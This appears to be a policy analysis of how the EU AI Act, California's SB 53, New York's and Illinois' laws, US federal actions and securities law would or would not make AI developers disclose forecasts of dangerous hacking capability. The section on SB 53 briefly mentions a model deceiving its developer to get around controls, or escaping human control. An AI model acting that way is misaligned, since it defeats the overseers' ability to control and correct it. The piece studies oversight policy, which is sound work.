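The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Act's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. According to recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know this before training is complete because they allocate computing power in advance.

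In the example, the notice would be due by the middle of March. But the developer has to show only that the model will meet the threshold, which it can do with the planned compute alone, so it can leave out the forecast of 67 per cent.

The developer may also argue in its notice that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. A flat curve of hacking scores would support that argument, so the procedure gives developers a reason to file reassuring forecasts but no similar reason to file alarming ones.

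Small experimental models are mostly outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion also covers a powerful model it planned to keep for its own research. If that argument succeeded, the Act would miss some of the models that matter most for accelerating AI research.

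### Forecasts in the EU's code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show developers how to comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, as Georgetown University's CSET notes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that divides each major risk into tiers. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the code has a section for these estimates called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

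This is the closest current rules come to requiring developers to forecast a dangerous capability and file the forecast. If the developer in the example had set its next hacking tier at 50 per cent, its curve would indicate that the model due in July would reach it. The developer would have to include that estimate in the framework it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. But it would not have to include the three small-run scores behind the estimate, and it could give a range too wide to be useful. The estimate might also be old, because the code lets developers wait up to a year between full reviews of their frameworks.

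The model report gives more detail, describing a model's risks and the developer's safeguards. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must provide this report before they place a model on the market. It must describe any scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capabilities, so the code explicitly covers some scaling evidence. In the example, however, that description could arrive as late as the end of September.

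The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle", so a signatory can't leave all its testing until training ends. The Act also requires developers to test models with systemic risk, which makes it harder for them to avoid unfavorable results by not testing. But neither the Act nor the code prescribes a standard set of hacking tests on small models, and developers have considerable freedom to choose their methods.

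Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The AI Office can demand a developer's documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance, and can evaluate the model itself. A notice about a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be a good reason to ask for the private forecast. The office could use its powers to obtain it if officials know enough to ask and can connect the forecast to a duty under the Act.

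The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine developers for giving it incomplete or misleading answers.

### California's reports on internal use

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the most detailed reporting duties now in force in the United States. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply to companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million.

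Every three months, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They may choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

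This duty would not cover the developer's March forecast, because the planned model did not yet exist and so could not be used, and the small models are below the threshold. If the company filed at the end of each quarter, its first summary covering the finished model would arrive on 30 September, seven months after the forecast and one day before release.

The state might find out slightly earlier if staff used a checkpoint during training, because the checkpoint would arguably be a frontier model once the run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the planned total. But the company would only have to summarise the assessments it had made, and SB 53 does not specify which tests it must run.

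The threshold also leaves some trained models uncovered, including most of the Claude models released in 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. A lower compute threshold would cover more models, but companies would still not have to report forecasts unless lawmakers also changed the reporting requirements.

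Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or other actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither a high hacking score in an ordinary test nor a forecast of such a score counts as an incident.

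### Company promises that California can enforce

SB 53 could reach further through the companies' own policies. Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities. If a company promised in its framework to report any forecast above 50 per cent, California could fine it for breaking that promise.

Existing promises tend to be weaker. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, which says the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model "has reached" a critical capability level and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. This wording covers capabilities a model already has, and "aim" does not commit the company to sharing anything. Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version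 and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer announced in March that its next model would have no dangerous hacking ability, the private forecast could be strong evidence against the developer. But the developer could stay silent without breaking this rule, and the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. California would probably have difficulty applying the rule to a statement like the one in Anthropic's August risk report, which was accurate but incomplete.

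SB 53 does more for employees who want to report a forecast. Companies may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The danger can come from a smaller model, because this part of the law defines catastrophic risk using the broader term "foundation model", which has no compute threshold. The protection may not cover a researcher who fits scaling curves but has no responsibility for safety. An employee would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities already posed the danger, which is hard to show from an uncertain forecast.

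### What California has disclosed about its filings

California has set up a portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Both kinds of filing are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical incidents. The report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so outsiders may not learn how many companies filed them or whether any contained forecasts.

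The law became more favourable to developers shortly before it passed. Amendments made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty.

A limit of $1 million per violation is low compared with what a developer can save by staying silent. In the worked example in the section on economic theory, the expected penalty had to exceed $7 million to make the developer test and $50 million to make it disclose a hazard. A company that missed four quarterly filings in California would be fined at most $4 million for them. The company might worry more about its reputation, or about angering officials, than about the fine.

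*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better rules later. It says the state still needs stronger arrangements for assessing models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that could fully automate AI research. The lack of such a response is a large gap for scaling evidence. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list AI research acceleration, so a company need not treat faster research as a catastrophic risk unless it contributes to one of the listed harms.

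### New York and Illinois from 2027

New York and Illinois have adopted much of California's approach, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds for compute and revenue. It also requires summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule.

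New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has happened. A slow internal investigation is therefore less likely to delay a report than under the FDA's 15-day rule. The shorter deadline doesn't help regulators get forecasts, because New York defines an incident the same way California does.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement must list the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but it need not include planned compute, tests or expected capabilities.

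Section 1429 allows the new office that administers the law, part of the Department of Financial Services, to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could use this power to require forecasts of dangerous capabilities without new legislation, though companies might dispute how far the power extends.

New York intends to keep internal-use summaries secret, but its law appears to contain a drafting error. The law exempts reports filed under section 1421 from public-records requests, but developers file the summaries under section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and trade-secret protections may also apply. Still, a developer deciding how much to put in a sensitive summary would prefer a clear guarantee.

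Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. It follows the same template as the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but adds an annual independent third-party audit from 2028. The auditor's access covers all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm expects few qualified candidates, since AI safety specialists may lack audit experience and ordinary auditors may lack technical knowledge.

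An auditor could see private scaling evidence, particularly if the company states in its framework that it uses such evidence to set safeguards. But the audit covers whether the company complied with the law, not whether its next model will be dangerous. Illinois officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report. Under the senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact trade secrets, so the auditor may learn much more than the government.

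In both states the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Four missed filings could cost a company up to $10 million, which exceeds the $7 million in the worked example if the state detects every violation and always imposes the maximum.

### The June 2026 order and the licensing dispute

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 (titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology) called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It did not require developers to report forecasts. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period. By July the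 government was negotiating standards that would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad.

In the example, access 30 days before release would begin on 1 September. Officials could then test the model directly, which would tell them more about its abilities than the forecast would. But by then six months would have passed in which defenders could have prepared and the company could have improved its security. Officials would also get no access to a model that the developer never plans to release.

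On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

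For the few most advanced developers, the system looks more like licensing than the administration's order suggests. The administration's best reply is that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers do not have to apply for permission, and the law sets no general standard that a model must meet. But a company that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market has good reason to wait for approval, even if the procedure is officially voluntary.

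It lacks one of licensing's main advantages for disclosure, a list of evidence that every applicant must provide. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release details of the arrangements. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government may volunteer forecasts, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their warnings about cryptography, or it may withhold them because it thinks an alarming forecast would invite another ban. Outsiders cannot tell which response is more common.

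### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can obtain private evidence without an AI reporting law. In October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

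A forecast could fall within such a demand if it showed that a company had misled customers about safety. If the developer in the example advertised its new model as unable to help hackers, the 67 per cent forecast would help investigators show that the company had reason to know otherwise. Investigators could ask for the original records and question the people who wrote them, whereas California receives only summaries.

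But the FTC must first open an investigation, and its authority concerns unfair or deceptive conduct. It has no routine way to learn of a forecast in March, and a company that has made no claims about an unfinished model has not deceived customers about it. The agency may get the forecast so late that it is useful mainly for assigning blame.

The investigation also shows why developers worry about how governments use their evidence. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The agency said people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, but Anthropic was the only company it confirmed by name. It planned to send demands to more organisations later.

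### Forecasts that matter to investors

Securities law produced the clearest recent disclosure of a forecast about AI research acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to file an S-1, which describes a company's business and the risks to investors. In an amended version on 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The policy applies when a company observes or expects the specified speed-up. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

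That is a public statement about models that may not yet exist, made under a law with no special rules for AI. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in an S-1, so a company has a strong reason to correct an incomplete account. But METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration five days earlier, and Anthropic might not have made the statement when it did without that assessment.

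The filing gave Anthropic's conclusion but not the experiments behind it. Securities law is unlikely to produce much more detail, because the test is whether information would matter to a reasonable investor. An official might care greatly about a small rise in biological-weapons risk that would hardly affect a company's value. The same forecast might be material to a company that sells mainly AI models but not to one with a large advertising business. Congress gave many corporate forecasts some protection from lawsuits but excluded those made in an initial public offering, so a company preparing to go public has reason to prefer a general warning to a precise figure.

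Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule might cover a theft of model weights, but it would not cover a prediction that a future model will be able to steal another company's data, because no incident has occurred.

### The gap for an alarming test

In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad American duty to disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A company may have no clear obligation to publish a worrying test result unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule. California's confidential summaries narrow this gap for finished models that a company uses internally, but not for the small runs that could give the earliest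 warning.

So in the example, the developer would not have to tell any American official about its forecast in March. It would have to tell the European Commission about the size of the run if it planned to sell the model in Europe, and a signatory to the code would have to give the AI Office an estimated date for the next risk tier. The table shows what each regime covers, and its last column deals with forecasts about a model that the developer has not yet trained.

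| Regime | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Secrecy | Does it cover the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or expected | Proof that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Officials must protect trade secrets | No, only the expected compute |
| EU code of practice | Signing the code, then each framework update and model release | Estimated date of the next risk tier, risk assessments, new scaling laws | AI Office | Full documents are confidential | Partly: the date and reasons, but not the small-run scores |
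| EU AI Act, information demand | Request from the AI Office | Information needed to assess compliance | AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | Possibly, if officials ask |
| California SB 53 | Internal use, release or a critical incident | Summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services; the public at release | Internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from records requests | No, unless the company's own framework promises it |
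| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus company details | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar exemption, with an apparent drafting error | No, but the office could try to add it |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | As in California, plus an annual audit from 2028 | As in California, plus company details and an audit report | State emergency agency and attorney general | Similar exemption; companies may redact the audit report | No, though an auditor might see it |
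| US order of June 2026 | Planned release of an advanced model | Early access to the model, voluntarily | Federal government | The government has withheld details | No |
| US export controls | Government action on particular technology | No regular safety filing | Commerce Department | Depends on the case | No |
| FTC investigation | Suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | Documents and testimony | FTC | Mostly confidential during the investigation | Only if it falls within a demand |
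| US securities law | Sale of shares to the public, or other events that require a filing | Risks and incidents that matter to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Mostly public | Only if it is material to investors |

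## Proposals for disclosure compared

Researchers, advocacy groups and at least one developer have proposed ways to close the gap in present law. They agree that governments should receive more evidence but disagree about what should trigger a report. A developer might have to report when it plans a large training run, when it finds a worrying skill in a model, or when 90 days have passed. The trigger largely determines whether officials would learn of the hacking forecast in March or July.

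### When a developer would have to report

Belfield would have companies report before a major training run. A company would state the run's dates, compute and expected capability, how it will monitor the model during training, who will test it, and how many weeks the testers will have. If a company expects a model to come close to a danger threshold but has booked outside testers for only one week, an official could object while the plan can still change. Belfield doesn't ask for the small-model scores behind the capability forecast, so the official could question the forecast but couldn't refit the scaling curve to check it.

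In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, propose a trigger that could come earlier. They break each dangerous capability into the simpler skills it requires. A burglar robbing a vault, for example, must be able to pick locks, and before that to hold the tools. The skills form a series of zones that ends at a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would report each skill when its internal tests first detected it. Pistillo and Stix think even the two weeks the EU's AI Act allows for its notice are too long.

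This approach suits small models, which often fail a complete attack but may manage part of one. For hacking, the zones might be finding a known flaw, writing code that exploits it, and breaking into a whole network without help. But developers would have to agree on the skills and their order, and a model might reach the last zone without passing through the others in order. Reporting that a model has reached the second zone wouldn't show how much more compute it would need to reach the third, so officials would still want the curve.

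Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, combine a calendar with a trigger. Their proposal covers models that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or producing training data. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of these models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four items:

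- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them
- what safeguards are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

Under the first item, officials would learn about a company's powerful unreleased models. Like California's summaries, the item would not cover the March forecast.

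METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), sent to the US government while it was drafting its AI plan, recommends preparing duties that become stricter as models become larger or more dangerous. Developers would report training runs above a certain size and might have to publish some of their danger test results. If those results suggested an imminent, serious risk, officials might have to review the largest new models before development. METR also suggested the government might want to require stronger security because of "forecasted, measured, or demonstrated capabilities". A forecast alone could then change a developer's duties, which is unusual among these proposals. METR presented most of these measures as preparations for worse circumstances, not rules to adopt at once.

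*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold, which may be harder to define.

| Proposal | What developers disclose | Trigger | Recipient | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Training plans, danger tests, incidents, safeguards | Left open | Government; other developers and outside experts see the safety information | Officials may seek more tests or new rules |
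| Pistillo and Stix | Early components of dangerous capabilities | First detection in internal tests | AI safety institutes | Preparation, and tighter secrecy closer to the red line |
| Belfield | Dates, compute, expected capability, testing plans | A planned major training run | The public or trusted governments, depending on the item | Preparation, then a check on whether the company kept to its plan |
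| Charnock and colleagues | Abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models | Significant change or 90 days | Public summary; fuller report to regulators or reviewers | Outside scrutiny, but no new powers |
| METR | Large training runs, some danger test results, automation of research | Thresholds of scale or capability | Government, with some results public | Stronger security, or review before development |

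### Who would see the curve

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing some of the evidence with competitors. Only the government would receive training plans, including compute, data and methods. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive danger test results and information about incidents and safeguards. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

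This division would separate the performance results in a scaling curve from the compute used to achieve them. In the hacking example, competitors could see a small model's score of 17 per cent, and that hacking skill was rising, because this is evidence of a dangerous ability. Only the government would know how much compute was involved. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, and they don't define a precise boundary. They suggest removing companies' names from some reports to competitors, although a distinctive test could still identify the company that ran it.

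Pistillo and Stix would send the evidence to government AI safety institutes instead. The institutes would protect it more strictly as a capability approached the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would share it with foreign institutes that could keep it safe. Sharing it would give a country such as Britain a regular source of warnings about models developed elsewhere. It would also increase the risk of theft, because several governments would hold the evidence.

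### Reporting the speed-up of AI research

Some proposals focus on the use of AI to speed up AI research. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework, published in October by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give the federal government a closer view of the process. It would help officials interpret a sudden rise in test scores, but would not let them predict how high the next model will score.

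METR's 2025 response suggests that companies could report the ratio of their research spending on compute to their research spending on labour. If a company spent $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on labour one year, then $9 billion and $1 billion the next, the ratio would rise from 4 to 9. This could mean that AI was doing more of the work, but also that the company had trained a larger model or that chips had become more expensive, so officials would need to ask the company why the ratio rose. Disclosing the ratio would reveal much less to competitors than disclosing training methods.

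Charnock and colleagues propose a similar measure, the share of a company's inference compute that goes to internal models. They warn that publishing a sharp increase could lead competitors to speed up their own research. A company could give the public a rounded or summarised figure and the regulator the exact one.

Anthropic (2026) itself proposed a framework in June that would require the largest developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency that could act on them. Quartz (2026) reports that the risks include the use of AI to accelerate AI development, and that the government could block or delay a release. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

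In November, Amodei added a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A regulator would need regular measurements of the acceleration to enforce such a limit. To provide them, Anthropic would probably have to give the regulator more than it has let METR publish.

### Subpoenas and open research

The journalist Kelsey Piper wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require it to hand over documents or testify. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea after METR's review, and thought Congress should see the full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. A subpoena requires no new AI law. It can cover small experiments, informal forecasts and the redacted analysis of bottlenecks, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

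Members of Congress have already asked Anthropic for information, and a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar about incidents involving the company's models called its unwillingness to provide that information "deeply concerning". Only a committee, not an individual member, can compel an answer. Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), so new committee chairs will decide whether to use that power.

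A subpoena gives Congress the evidence that exists on one date. In the hacking example, a February subpoena would obtain the small models' scores but not the forecast made in March, unless the committee kept asking. Congress might also publish what it received. Targeting Anthropic alone would penalise the company that has allowed the most detailed outside review, and could discourage its competitors from inviting reviewers. A committee could avoid this by demanding the same records from every leading developer.

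The most demanding proposal is total research transparency. It is part of Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project imagines the United States and China agreeing to show each other all their AI research. Everyone could see almost anything a company's researchers could see, including training code and scaling curves, and outsiders could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

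The main argument for open research is that nobody knows in advance which evidence will matter. Reviewers who must justify each question can ask only about dangers they have already thought of. If the research were open, thousands of scientists could look for other dangers, and a company's competitors, who understand the work best, could point out broken rules. Inspectors would also be much less likely to miss a company secretly training its models to serve its own interests.

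Under total transparency, companies would lose most of the commercial value of their methods, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who helped write Plan A, now think it may be good to start with domestic regulation (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because there would be less advanced research to steal. This reason assumes that American research stays secret. If the United States alone opened all its research, Chinese companies would not need to steal it, so total transparency makes sense only as part of an international agreement.

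### The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

In March 2025, Google asked the US government to oppose broad disclosure rules that would require "divulging trade secrets", help competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around safeguards. Like the other competitive objections, these apply mainly to publishing training methods, not to filing results in confidence.

Anthropic has defended its right to withhold information even from a legislature. In the letter refusing to give the Commons committee the unredacted METR report, White called the decision "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The letter concerned one report, and Anthropic supports other mandatory rules, but the refusal shows that in practice a voluntary system leaves the company to weigh the public's interest against its own and make the final decision.

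Voluntary sharing has had some success. METR saw more of Anthropic's private evidence than any current law would clearly have given a regulator, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government about cryptography though they had no specific duty to do so. Companies may also speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such access continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. An evaluator working inside the company could read the hacking forecast in March without the company having to file anything.

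Kolt and colleagues suggest making voluntary promises harder to abandon. Each developer would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as it reported in good faith. But a company could still decline to join, and would be most likely to do so when it expected bad results, which is when the evidence would matter most. Voluntary sharing is therefore a good way to learn from cooperative companies, but it would often fail to detect uncooperative ones.

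### Rushed reports and unread ones

Tying reports to model releases creates different problems. If a company can't release a model until it has finished a report, staff will be under pressure to finish by the launch date, even if the report is poor. Officials may also come to treat release as the moment when danger begins, although someone could steal or misuse the model earlier. And a company would not have to report on a model it never released.

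Reports on a regular schedule avoid the time pressure of a launch deadline. Charnock and colleagues prefer them for internal models, though they acknowledge that also requiring reports after significant changes could bring back some of that pressure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a common standard for reports under three sets of rules to reduce duplication.

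With quarterly reports, officials have to judge new models partly from results for older ones. This is reasonable if safeguards have a buffer, meaning they would also be adequate for any model the company could plausibly train in the next six months. But if the pace of progress doubles, a six-month buffer lasts only three months. Officials can use scaling forecasts to work out how large the buffer needs to be, which is a good reason to include them in every quarterly report.

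Even a careful report achieves little if the government body that receives it cannot use it. Kolt and colleagues say such bodies need secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the duties in a blueprint OpenAI published in June have to come in a certain order and depend on conditions that OpenAI did not state. For scaling evidence, those conditions would include officials who can tell a good forecast from a bad one and an agreed set of tests.

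A weak regulator could still keep dated records that others might use later, as Turner's team did with the FDA's files. Such records would help researchers measure how well companies forecast, but they wouldn't protect anyone from the next model. They could even do harm if the public assumed officials had checked them.

### One forecast under two designs

The hacking example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. The developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and forecasts that the model will solve 39 per cent of the exercises, with a range of 26 to 54 per cent. The threshold for concern is 50 per cent, which is above the central forecast but within the range.

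Under advance filing, the developer registers the run, gives the regulator the curve in confidence, and then reports test results halfway through training and at the end. Under threshold reporting, the developer reports only if a model scores at least 50 per cent, and has 15 days to do so. Suppose the halfway checkpoint scores 41 per cent and the finished model scores 52. The dates follow the example in the section on present law.

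| Date | Event | Regulator's knowledge under advance filing | Regulator's knowledge under threshold reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer makes the forecast | The curve, and that 50% is within the range | Nothing |
| 1 April | Training starts | The planned compute and tests | Nothing |
| 16 May | Halfway checkpoint scores 41% | Scores are running ahead of the forecast | Nothing |
| 1 July | Staff start using the finished model | The final result is due by 14 July | Nothing |
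| 10 July | Finished model scores 52% | The result arrives within four days | Nothing yet |
| 25 July | Deadline for a threshold report | The regulator has had the result for 11 days | The model scored 52% |
| 1 October | Release | Seven months of evidence | Ten weeks of warning |

With advance filing, the regulator could act in March. It could ask the developer to protect the weights as if the model will cross the threshold, and reserve specialists to test it in July. By May it would have a better forecast. If a checkpoint performs like a finished model with the same compute, the curve predicts a score of about 31 per cent at the halfway point. The actual score is 10 points higher, and adding the remaining predicted progress raises the forecast to about 50 per cent. The regulator could then warn network defenders and ask the developer to delay internal use until its security was ready.

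With threshold reporting, the regulator would hear nothing for almost 21 weeks after the forecast. It would still have time to test the model and warn hospitals before the public release. But staff would already have used the model for more than three weeks, and a thief could have copied the weights, which would have had only the protection the developer chose.

Luck could prevent even that late report. If the model's true success rate is 52 per cent, it has about a 31 per cent chance of scoring below 50 on one run of 100 exercises. If the developer runs the test five times and counts only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 84 per cent. If the score is below 50, the regulator would hear nothing and could not tell whether the model was safe, had scored low by chance, or had not been tested.

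The law could instead require a report whenever the forecast range includes 50 per cent. That would bring the warning forward to March, but it would also give the developer a reason to claim more certainty than it has. If the developer varied the slope of its curve by 0.15 instead of 0.3, the range would narrow to 32 to 46 per cent and no report would be due. The regulator would have to set the method for calculating the range, or widen the range according to the developer's past errors.

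Advance filing also has drawbacks. An official might relax after seeing that 39 per cent is below the threshold. If the finished model scored only 33 per cent, the developer might have paid for months of extra security that it didn't need. Thieves could also steal any filing, including those about models that turn out to be harmless.

Paperwork is a smaller problem, because developers do few large training runs. But the people who check the filings would need to understand scaling curves and have the power to demand an explanation when a model scores higher than forecast.

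Neither design works if the developer skips the hacking test, so both need a separate duty to test. Both would also miss some of the earliest evidence. The developer must have tested its three small models before it made the forecast on 1 March, perhaps months before. Under Pistillo and Stix's proposal, the developer would have reported the first small model that showed one of the agreed skills. The regulator would then have known, before the developer had planned the large run, that hacking ability was developing, although not how quickly it would grow.
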